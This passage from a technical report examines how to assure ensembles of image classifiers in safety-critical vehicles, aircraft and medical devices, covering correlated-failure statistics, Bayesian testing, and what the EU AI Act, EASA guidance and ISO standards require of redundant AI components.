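Gottschalk and colleagues worked out what this means for a car that should be safer than a human driver. They started from German traffic in 2019, when there were about four deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. Their best case then builds up as follows:

| Step | Best-case assumption | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per death | 250 million km, with one labelled frame every 10 metres | 25 billion |
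| Statistical evidence | 95% confidence and no failures (× 3) | 75 billion |
| Safety compared with human drivers | Ten times safer (× 10) | 750 billion |
| Perception's share of the acceptable risk | One half (× 2) | 1.5 trillion |

The worst case, with stricter choices at every step, needs about 23,000 trillion frames. Even in the best case, labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's GDP that year.

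With two independent members, the number of frames required would fall from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, which would cost about €40 million to label at the same price. But with a correlation of only 0.01, the requirement is still about 15 billion frames. By the earlier approximation for rare errors, this correlation reduces the requirement by a factor of 100 at most. The requirement rises to 36.9 billion frames when the researchers divide the statistical risk between the members and give each its own test set.

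The researchers describe several of their assumptions as ad hoc, including the 10-metre spacing, the factor of ten and perception's share of the risk. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100. Their unit of testing is a kilometre with 100 labelled frames, and they define a failure as an error that causes a fatal accident, which a label alone does not identify. They also assume that the system fails only if both members fail, as when either can trigger braking by itself, so the calculation leaves out the additional false alarms. None of these choices affects the main result that a very small correlation removes most of the saving.

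### Proving that the correlation is low

Multiplying the classifiers' failure rates is justified only if the correlation between their failures is negligible. Gottschalk and colleagues show that establishing this takes about as much data as testing the ensemble directly.

If the system's target is p, each of two independent members may have an error rate of √p. For the multiplication to be roughly right, the correlation must be no larger than about √p either. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from n images typically misses it by about 1/√n. The developer therefore needs z/√n to be at most √p, where z depends on the desired confidence. This gives:

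n = z² / p

With a target of 1 in 10,000 and z = 1.645, n is about 27,000, compared with 30,000 for the direct test. The saving is small because evidence about the overlap comes from joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures the developer wanted to avoid counting. Independent members with 1% errors would fail together on about three of the 27,000 images, and with so few events the formula is only approximate. Even a correlation of 0.01 would double the joint failure rate, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

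### Measuring joint failures directly

The simplest way to avoid assuming independence is to test the whole ensemble, including its combining rule, as one classifier. The failure-free formula then applies to the system's wrong answers, however the members' errors overlap. The amount of test data needed depends on the reliability claimed, not on the number of members.

In the running example, A and B accept 250 wrong answers in 10,000 images, a rate of 2.5%. When errors are this frequent, 10,000 images are plenty to estimate their rate, and the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 2.8%.

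Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to demonstrate failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 by testing. This requires test cases that occur with the same probabilities as in operation and a sound procedure for deciding whether an answer is right.

A learned classifier can meet both conditions for modest claims, but the second becomes harder to meet as the claim gets stronger. To support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000, wrong labels that hide errors must be much rarer than that. The label error rate of at least 6% that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for ImageNet is hundreds of times too high. Several people would have to label each test image independently, and even then they may make the same mistakes on blurred or unfamiliar signs.

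Data from real operation avoids staged tests but can make the right answer harder to establish. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can order a car to brake. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented one. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on the simulation used.

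### The beta factor

Hardware engineers often estimate common-cause failures without observing them. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, offers a method based on the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partner. If a component fails at rate λ, both fail together from a common cause at rate βλ, and the component's remaining failures, at rate (1 − β)λ, are treated as independent.

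The engineer finds β by answering a checklist. Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, count 37 questions about eight kinds of protection, such as physical separation, staff training and control of the environment. One question asks whether the signal cables of the two channels follow separate routes. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reports in *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* that the total score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves.

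A and B are far outside this range. B is wrong on 310 of A's 500 errors, or 62%. A β of 10% would give about 70 joint failures in the 10,000 images, including those expected by chance, instead of the 310 observed.

The method is meant for hardware. Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*, a European Commission page on the standard, describes the annex as a way to quantify hardware-related common-cause failures. Two networks that learned the same wrong labels could still score well if they ran on separate boards with separate cables and power supplies.

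Even for hardware, engineers disagree about the values. SINTEF's reviews of recorded failures suggest that 10% is too low for some facilities and component types. Rao and colleagues (2026) find in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that the method often gives overly cautious estimates and reflects the technology of its time. In their railway data, most common-cause failures came from operation, whereas the standard emphasises design. They also note that the standard doesn't explain the basis for each question's score. Their version adds 33 questions and allows a β of up to 30%, which is still less than half the value for A and B.

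A developer could instead measure β from test images, but that means measuring joint failures directly. A single value would also be misleading, because in the earlier breakdown by lighting, B shares 37% of A's errors by day and 91% at night.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the error rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. Unlike the failure-free formula, this method gives a probability that the classifier meets its target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that, in practice, assessors can rarely justify the complete prior that the calculation needs.

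Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method searches all priors consistent with them for the one that gives the least favourable result. Suppose the assessor believes with probability a that the error rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable prior, a good classifier has an error rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, and a bad one is only just worse than 1 in 10,000, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. The number of failure-free images is then:

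n = ln(19 × (1 − a) / a) / (0.0001 − 0.00001)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5.

| Prior confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free images needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

Depending on how confident the assessor already is, the amount of testing required can thus fall by more than half or almost double. That confidence has to come from evidence such as earlier independent tests or experience with comparable systems. An assessor who knows that A and B are each wrong on 5% of images could not claim 90% confidence in an error rate of 1 in 100,000 for the pair. The method treats the ensemble as a whole, so it doesn't assume that the members fail independently. But an assessor who is confident mainly because the networks have different designs may be assuming independence without noticing.

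In the first row of the table, the least favourable prior could also give the good classifier an error rate of zero. A single error would then rule out the good classifier, and no later success could restore the assessor's confidence. The assessor can avoid this by assuming beforehand that no classifier is perfect. If the error rate must be at least 1 in a million, a test with one error needs about 54,000 images instead of 8,300. Salako and Muhammad also assume that a classifier is imperfect, and cite pedestrian detectors that still made errors in large standard evaluations.

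They also show that the type of error matters. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that a monitor's error rate is at most about 1 in 9 billion. The monitor gives about 900 billion correct answers and then fails once. If the assessor knows whether the failure was a missed hazard or a false alarm, and has a minimum rate for each type, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more correct answers to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who ignored the type would require about a thousandth as many. If the assessor has a minimum only for the total error rate, knowing the type makes it impossible to regain that confidence, because a good monitor might never have made that kind of error. Less detailed records can therefore make a system look safer, even when the method is meant to be cautious. This is a reason to log each ensemble member's answer, not just whether the system was right.

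### A complex channel with a simple partner

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is justified. One channel, A, is complex and sometimes fails. The other, B, is so simple that engineers can argue that it contains no design fault at all, which makes it "possibly perfect". Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where a software system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor. For such a pair:

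Probability that the system fails when needed ≤ probability that A fails × probability that B is imperfect

Perfection is a property of the whole channel and, unlike difficulty, doesn't vary from one situation to the next. If both probabilities are known, learning that A failed in a particular situation doesn't change the probability that B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby also assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

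In practice, the assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and a reason to doubt one channel can also be a reason to doubt the other. A failure of A might suggest that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to the two channels. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for a failure of A and 10⁻² for an imperfect B, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making A and B each ten times better would lower it only to about 10⁻⁵, because C would not change.

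A 2005 incident illustrates common causes of failure. An Airbus A340 lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. A shared misconception about when those computers were healthy made the independent check useless.

A learned classifier can serve as channel A, which needs only a failure probability supported by tests, but not as channel B, which must be claimed to be perfect. One observed failure disproves that claim, and engineers cannot fully specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixel values and then prove that a network meets the specification. For two networks, the calculation again needs the covariance of their difficulty functions. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel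 in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a network that is wrong on 5% of images is far from quasi-perfect too.

The partner would have to be simpler, such as a radar check that brakes whenever it detects an object within the stopping distance. The claim of perfection would cover the whole channel, so a radar that cannot detect some pedestrians would not qualify, however simple its software. The radar's needless stops would also count against the system. The argument works best for hazards that a simple measurement can detect, which excludes misreading a traffic sign.

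### Video frames, new conditions and reused images

All these calculations need a count of independent trials, and video makes it easy to overcount. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes. If each sign stays in view for three seconds, those frames show about 330 signs. A network that reads a sign correctly in one frame will probably do so in the next, so the frames may provide only as much evidence as 330 independent trials. A test without errors would then support a claim that the error rate is below about 0.9%, instead of 0.01%. It is safer to count each encounter with a sign as one trial, though even separate encounters are related if they all come from the same snowy afternoon.

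Gottschalk and colleagues' 10-metre spacing does not solve this, because the same low sun can affect the camera for several kilometres. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, instead let the probability of failure depend on whether the previous test failed. Research on conservative methods continues in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), which cites their work.

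Salako and Muhammad applied a similar model to their monitor. The more the assessor doubted that outcomes were independent, the less confidence the same failure-free record could support. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, confidence first rose with the number of successes but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run of successes can mean that the system is reliable or that conditions stayed easy throughout. More footage from the same quiet road therefore adds little, and a developer should collect footage from new roads, seasons and cameras.

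The result also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. A and B share far more failures at night than by day, so a daytime test provides almost no evidence about their performance at night. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 separately for each of ten operating conditions takes about 300,000 failure-free images in total. If all ten claims must hold together with 95% confidence, it takes about 530,000.

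Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant software updates, and they count further training and new decision thresholds as updates. Replacing an ensemble member or changing the combining rule therefore also calls for new evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for reusing some of the old evidence if the assessor can justify believing that the new version is no worse. They also cite work on staged deployment, in which a small fleet builds up a record before a larger fleet starts operating.

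Finally, the failure-free formula assumes that the developer fixed the system before seeing the test images. If the developer tries 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 and each on 30,000 fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If all 20 versions were fixed in advance and share one test set, the developer can correct for choosing among them by dividing α by 20, which raises the requirement to about 60,000 images. Choosing among 364 groups of three, the number Rosales and colleagues compared, would require about 89,000. The correction is larger than necessary when the candidates tend to pass or fail together.

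A developer who examines the failures, retrains the network to remove them and repeats the test on the same images cannot apply such a correction. The second test mainly shows that the repair worked on those images. A new claim must be tested on images that were not used in the repair.

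## What do regulators and standards require?

Regulators and standards bodies expect developers who rely on redundancy to show that the redundant parts do not fail together. No current rule requires an ensemble of classifiers, and the main standards do not limit how strongly the members' errors may be correlated.

The texts differ in legal force. A law such as the EU's AI Act binds developers directly. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, but following one that the authority accepts is often the easiest way to show compliance. Guidance describes what an authority expects but is not binding, and a draft may change before it takes effect.

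### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that serve as safety components in products already covered by EU product law. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

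Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Redundancy is optional, since robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which can include backup plans. The article does not mention ensembles, independence or common causes, so a developer could describe five networks trained on the same wrong labels as technical redundancy. The developer would still have to show that the system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and those five networks would add little resilience. Article 15 also requires measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate, but an ordinary vote is weak protection against both.

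Under Article 11, developers must write technical documentation before they sell the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the main design choices, how the software components feed into each other, the training data, and signed and dated test reports. For an ensemble, this would cover the members and the combining rule. It would not necessarily include a count of shared failures, because Annex IV does not require one.

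According to Mondaq, the full set of high-risk requirements applies directly to medical devices, but for motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, the EU relies on each sector's laws to incorporate AI requirements. A developer of a retinal scan classifier therefore has to prepare for Articles 11 and 15, while a developer of a runway detector has to follow the rules that aviation authorities base on them.

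High-risk systems already in service on the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing an ensemble member could count as such a change, so a developer who plans to do this should check with the assessor first.

### Independence in aviation safety assessments

Aircraft designers already check claims of independence using common mode analysis, which is described in ARP4761A, a safety assessment guideline that SAE International published in December 2023. The engineer looks for every place where the safety assessment relies on two failures being independent, typically because the aircraft is in danger only if both occur, and then for anything that could cause both, such as a shared requirement, component, manufacturing process or environment. If A and B both had to miss a runway before the aircraft was in danger, this search should reveal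 their shared training images, labels, camera and pretrained backbone. The guideline is voluntary, but aviation authorities are used to seeing it.

Common mode analysis was designed for conventional equipment, in which engineers do not assign software a probability of failure. They follow a strict development process, treat any remaining error as a possible common cause, and choose an architecture that limits its effects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes this practice in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. For learned classifiers, EASA says that where a safety assessment is quantitative, test results should also provide a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. It acknowledges in a footnote that connecting machine learning probabilities with those used in safety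 analysis remains challenging.

Issue 02 covers systems that assist people and systems that cooperate with them under human oversight. EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, so applicants should expect questions based on it, even though it is not a regulation and EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance.

In its most relevant passage, on verifying redundant designs, EASA asks for particular care when a developer duplicates a function to improve reliability, and suggests checking that "items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors". This is one method the agency expects to accept, and others are possible. The check applies only to items that must be independent, so a developer who tests the whole ensemble as one classifier, and does not claim that its members fail independently, could reasonably argue that it does not apply.

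Taken literally, "uncorrelated" is a very strict condition. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two networks from the same training procedure have uncorrelated errors on average only if every image is equally hard. A and B, with an error correlation of 0.60, would clearly fail. Whether a better pair passed would depend on the number of test images, and EASA specifies neither that number nor a tolerance. An estimate from 10,000 images is typically off by about 0.01. If each network is wrong on 0.1% of images, even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures eleven times as frequent as under independence.

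EASA also sketches how a developer might get from test results to safety requirements:

1. Describe the network's inputs and outputs, along with the conventional software that processes them.
2. List the ways in which the AI part of the system can fail.
3. Choose performance measures and the thresholds that safety demands.
4. Convert the measured performance into a probability for each type of failure.
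5. Add a margin for the difference between performance in development and in operation.
6. Work out how the software after the network changes those probabilities.
7. Find the conditions in which errors are most frequent, and reduce their effects.

The combining rule would normally belong in the sixth step. EASA expects that such processing will usually improve performance, but a majority vote can do worse than its members, so the developer has to measure the effect. If the rule allows rejection, the developer should assess missing answers as well as wrong ones. In the seventh step, the developer would find that A and B fail together mostly at night.

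The fifth step is difficult for neural networks. EASA asks for a mathematical limit on the gap between errors in development and in operation, and gives a formula based on the VC dimension, a measure of the network's complexity. For a network with a VC dimension of one million and ten million training images, the formula allows a gap of about 55 percentage points, which is too large to support a safety claim. EASA recognises that such limits are often too loose and points to an alternative that relies on a large separate test set. For an ensemble, the limit would naturally be calculated for the combined output.

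### No reduction in assurance level

Aircraft designers can normally use redundancy to reduce the assurance required of each component. Each aircraft function has a development assurance level from A to E, where A applies if a failure could be catastrophic. Under ARP4754B, SAE's guideline for developing aircraft systems, two independently developed items at level B can together support a function at level A, because an error in one should not appear in the other.

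In Issue 02, EASA for now rules out any reduction in assurance level for items inside an AI/ML constituent, its term for the part of a system that contains machine learning. It will initially accept only applications in which these items are below level B. A developer therefore cannot combine two level C networks inside one constituent and present them as a level B runway detector. EASA says it set the limit because it has little operational experience with its own guidance and lacks accepted methods for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

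If a system contains several AI/ML constituents, the safety analysis can assign them different levels, so it matters where the developer draws the boundary around each one. Putting A and B in separate constituents does not make their errors more independent, so the analysis would still have to deal with the images and labels they share.

### Data, training and reused networks

Several of EASA's objectives for data and training affect how likely an ensemble's members are to share errors, although EASA doesn't mention ensembles in any of them. It comes closest when it asks for a description of the model's architecture, "including the use of sub-models if any".

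This part of the guidance uses "independence" differently, to mean that developers should keep the test images separate from those used for training and tuning. This separation prevents an overly favourable test result, but an applicant could still satisfy the objective with five networks all trained on the same collection of images.

Better data can still remove a common cause of failure, which helps every member of the ensemble. EASA asks developers to look for errors caused by single-source data, differences between cameras, and human labeling mistakes. The training data should also cover all the operating conditions for which the developer designs the AI part, which EASA calls the operational design domain.

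It is hard to prove that the data covers this range. EASA commissioned a two-year research project on the problem, which *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) summarises. The project identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, and tested selected methods on images, speech and the lookup tables of a collision avoidance system for drones. No method could measure even some of these factors separately, and experts had to interpret the results of every method carefully. The report is research and does not bind EASA. Its findings suggest that a developer cannot rely on a software tool to rule out a training data gap shared by all members of an ensemble.

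EASA lists random starting values as a possible source of instability, and wants developers to show that repeated training gives consistent results. In a standard deep ensemble, however, the members differ because of these starting values. If five networks with different starting values behave almost identically, that is good evidence of stable training, but also a sign that running all five adds little protection.

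Developers who reuse a trained network should check that its intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance and documentation suit the new task. This assessment covers each network separately and does not address whether two ensemble members share a backbone, so a developer could complete it for both and still miss a common cause of failure.

EASA also warns that changing the data or training in response to test results may make the test images unusable for the next version. After approval, developers should monitor the system in service and record data that would reveal falling safety margins. For an ensemble, recording each member's answer would make sense, because the combined output alone does not show whether the members are disagreeing more often.

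### Aviation rules in preparation

The EU is now turning this guidance into aviation rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the work, names Issue 02 as the basis and lists the regulations that EASA intends to amend, including those on airworthiness, air operations and drones. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 11 and 15. A second proposal, due in 2026 according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

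Neither proposal is law yet. Comments on the first closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to them and that the second proposal was still to come.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to other AI techniques and to advanced automation. EASA defines advanced automation, in a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, as operation with little or no human intervention in real time. Redundancy may matter more in such systems because there may be no pilot present to take over when an ensemble's members disagree.

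A joint working group of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has also been writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that sets out a development process for machine learning in aviation. It was still a draft in 2025. Developers can use the draft to prepare, but they cannot cite it as an accepted way of showing compliance until the group publishes it and the authority recognises it.

Until such rules exist, an authority can set a special condition, an additional requirement for a design that the existing specifications do not cover. *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a consultation document from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, takes this approach and describes the current specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning systems. An applicant who wants to use an ensemble should therefore agree early with the authority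 on what evidence of independence it will accept.

### Road vehicles

Four voluntary standards are relevant to classifiers in cars. The oldest, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Manufacturers often require their suppliers to follow it. Part 9 calls for an analysis of dependent failures, which include common cause failures and cascades, where one part's failure causes another's.

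ISO 26262 also lets developers split a safety requirement between redundant parts. A requirement at ASIL D, the highest of its four integrity levels, can become two requirements at ASIL B if the parts are sufficiently independent. The dependent-failure analysis must either find no common cause that could violate the original requirement, or show that a safety measure controls each one. Duplicated software does not normally count as sufficiently independent. Networks trained from different starting values share a design, images and labels, although they are not exact copies. The analysis is mainly qualitative, and the standard does not specify how much correlation between the parts' errors is acceptable.

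Many dangerous perception errors do not involve the kind of fault that ISO 26262 covers. A network can run as designed and still misread a snow-covered sign. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from such shortcomings. Under this standard, developers look for the conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk, and test the system in known and unfamiliar situations. Darkness would be a triggering condition for both A and B. Developers who used only ISO 26262 could confirm that the two networks have separate processors and power supplies but miss that they fail on the same night scenes.

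ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and must review within three years. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from requirements and data to monitoring in use, and treats redundant architectures as one of several ways to reduce risk. It does not give a numerical limit for shared errors either.

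UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, reached its third edition in 2023. It requires developers to present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The many topics the argument should address include whether redundant parts could fail from a common cause. Developers choose the design and must defend it, so an ensemble is neither required nor excluded. This approach suits classifiers because a reviewer can ask for evidence about an ensemble's particular members, but its value depends on how thoroughly the reviewer does so.

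### General industry and space

IEC 61508 is the general standard behind many of these industry standards. Its beta factor comes closest to a numerical allowance for shared failures, but the IEC designed it for hardware. In January 2024, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but it discusses ensembles, along with redundancy and diversity, as possible architectural measures.

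The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, they need additional methods to show that it has the necessary properties, and for Class III, no adequate methods are known. A neural image classifier would rarely belong in Class I. Combining several classifiers does not move them into Class I, because nobody can specify in advance everything each one should recognise.

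In 2025, ISO and the IEC were still preparing a successor, TS 22440, meant to turn this advice into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. A technical specification carries more weight than a technical report, but it is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

ECSS, a standards body formed by space agencies and industry, publishes a *Machine learning handbook* (2024) for European space projects. The handbook offers supporting material, not requirements. It excludes software in criticality category A, whose failure could be catastrophic, and leaves each project to set its own standards. It recommends enclosing the learned component in a "safety cage", an architecture in which other processes run in parallel and keep the system away from dangerous states. A process that checks the component's answers need not be another classifier trained on the same data.

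The handbook also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that developers look for an F1 score above 0.9 and discard models below 0.8. F1 combines the share of real objects that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A model that finds 90% of obstacles, and whose detections are correct 90% of the time, scores 0.9 but still misses one obstacle in ten. The threshold is therefore far too low to support a safety claim, though it can help developers decide whether a model is worth developing further. It also applies to each model separately, so two models could both pass while missing the same obstacles.

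### Medical devices in the United States

US law requires developers of many medical devices to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their devices are safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA guidance describes the evidence the agency recommends, but neither draft nor final guidance binds developers.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks developers to describe how each model works and how they trained it, including any ensemble methods. It also recommends testing on data independent of the training data and reporting performance separately for relevant groups of patients. These results could show that an ensemble performs poorly on scans from one type of machine, but reviewers would also need each member's answers to tell whether the members make the same mistakes on those scans.

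Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, covers changes that a developer plans in advance. It is based on a provision of US law that lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The developer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as they stay within the plan.

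A plan of this kind could allow a developer to retrain one member of an ensemble on new scans. The test method should then cover the combined output as well as the new member. Suppose a replacement for B makes 400 errors instead of 500, but A gives the same wrong class on 300 of them. Although the replacement is more accurate, the pair now accepts 300 wrong answers instead of 250.

### Why a single limit on correlation would not work

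The error correlation ρ that a function can tolerate depends on how often its members are wrong, so a regulator could not fill the gap in these texts by choosing one acceptable value. If a function can tolerate joint failures on at most 1% of images, two members that are each wrong on 5% can have a ρ of at most about 0.16, but two that are each wrong on only 1% can have perfectly correlated errors and still meet the limit. A limit on joint failures, set separately for each dangerous error and operating condition, would be closer to what matters for safety. The developer currently has to propose such a limit and persuade the reviewer that it is low enough.

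| Subject | What the texts ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A description of the components (AI Act) or sub-models (EASA), and of any ensemble methods (FDA draft) | Whether to use an ensemble, and with how many members |
| Shared failures | Common mode analysis (ARP4761A), dependent-failure analysis (ISO 26262), or a check for uncorrelated errors (EASA) | How much error correlation is acceptable, and how many images are needed to measure it |
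| Training data | Complete, representative and correctly labelled data, with separate test images (EASA) | Whether members may share images, labels or a backbone |
| Combining rule | An estimate of how later processing changes the probability of failure (EASA) | Which rule to use, and how many rejections are acceptable |
| Credit for redundancy | Sufficient independence before splitting a requirement (ISO 26262); no reduction inside an AI/ML constituent (EASA) | What evidence would show that two neural networks are independent enough |
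| Later changes | Updated documentation (AI Act) or an approved plan for changes (FDA) | How much retesting of the whole ensemble a new member requires |

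## What should the review file for an ensemble contain?

The review file should contain each member's answers on the same labelled images, a list of everything the members have in common, and an argument that links this evidence to a specific safety claim. A reviewer who sees only the ensemble's overall accuracy cannot tell whether the additional networks protect against anything.

### How an assurance case links claims to evidence

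An assurance case, like the safety case that UL 4600 requires, is an argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the claims-argument-evidence notation, in which the developer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For example, a test can show how often the system reads a 20 as a 70, but no single test can show that a car obeys speed limits. The developer therefore has to explain why that result, together with others, is enough to support the broad claim.

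Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, also record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. If a developer claims that A and B from the running example fail independently, the 310 failures the two classifiers share are a rebutting defeater. Their training on the same labels is an undercutting defeater, and would be one even if nobody had tested them.

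Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the part of an assurance case that covers a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
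4. Train candidate models, select one and record the reasons.
5. Have people outside the development team test it on images the developers have never seen.
6. Install the model in the system and test the whole.

Each stage of the method ends with a written argument that follows a template. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking, follows the method and reports 34 pieces of evidence from it. These include three datasets, several logs and the test results, but no record of failures that two models share, because the method treats the component as a single model.

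### What published methods prescribe for redundancy

Hawkins and colleagues mention redundancy only briefly. They allow weaker requirements for a learned component if components that are not machine-learned provide redundancy, but they do not extend this to a second network. In one of their examples, a pedestrian detector with 80% accuracy processes consecutive frames, and the system uses the majority result. If the errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the real improvement could be much smaller, and the example does not require measuring it.

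Bloomfield and colleagues consider a learned sensor and a guard that checks it. They list as a defeater that the two may not be independent enough, for instance because both find similar situations difficult. They suggest giving the guard a different type of input or a separate computer. Otherwise, the developer can "justify a level of dependence" and allow for it when estimating confidence. If two classifiers share a camera and a set of labels, only this last option deals with their shared errors.

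*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), an earlier set of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, recommends that developers not assume independence and base their estimates of failure correlation on experimental data where possible. None of these publications lists the contents of a review file for an ensemble. The table below separates what they prescribe from what follows from the evidence on shared failures.

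| Item | What it lets a reviewer check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing an ensemble | Whether one network of equal cost would do as well | Inferred, although Hawkins and colleagues require reasons for the type of model |
| Description of each member | What the members share, and whether the tested versions are the installed ones | Hawkins and colleagues require most of this for one model |
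| Table of common causes | Which single faults could defeat several members | Inferred from the defeaters of Bloomfield and colleagues |
| Combining rule and fallback | What the system does with every combination of answers | Hawkins and colleagues require a safe response to wrong outputs, and the rest is inferred |
| Overlap results | How often members fail together, and where | The 2020 notes recommend measuring correlation, and the level of detail is inferred |
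| Results with each member removed | Whether every member contributes | Inferred |
| Examined shared failures | Why members fail together | Inferred |
| Timing and hardware limits | Whether the ensemble works on the real equipment | Hawkins and colleagues require this for one model |
| Claims not made | Where the evidence stops | Inferred |

### The choice of an ensemble, its members and their common causes

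The review file should explain in a page or two why the developer chose an ensemble. The explanation should include the result for a single network that uses the same amount of compute, the number of wrong answers each option accepts at the same rejection rate, and the number of combinations the developer tried before choosing this one.

For each member, the file should give the source of the training images, the people who labelled them and their instructions, any pretrained parts, the architecture and the version. A checksum, which is a short code calculated from the file of network weights, lets the reviewer confirm that the tested network is the one in the vehicle. The file should also describe the labelling method in full, because votes among people, like votes among networks, can evidently leave mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when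 the researchers took the correct answers from adjudication by three retinal specialists instead of the same specialists' majority vote.

The table of common causes has one row for each fault or condition that could affect several members. In this invented example, the developer has added a third member, C, which starts from the same pretrained backbone as B:

| Common cause | A | B | C | Protection |
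|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same labelling team and instructions | yes | yes | yes | A second team relabelled the test images |
| No snow-covered signs in the training images | yes | yes | yes | None |
| Same pretrained backbone | no | yes | yes | A does not use it |
| Same camera and cropping software | yes | yes | yes | The system checks for dirt on the lens |

A reviewer should look first at rows where every member is affected and nothing protects the system. Here, the developer has to either add snow-covered signs to the training data or exclude snow from the permitted conditions.

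### The combining rule and the fallback

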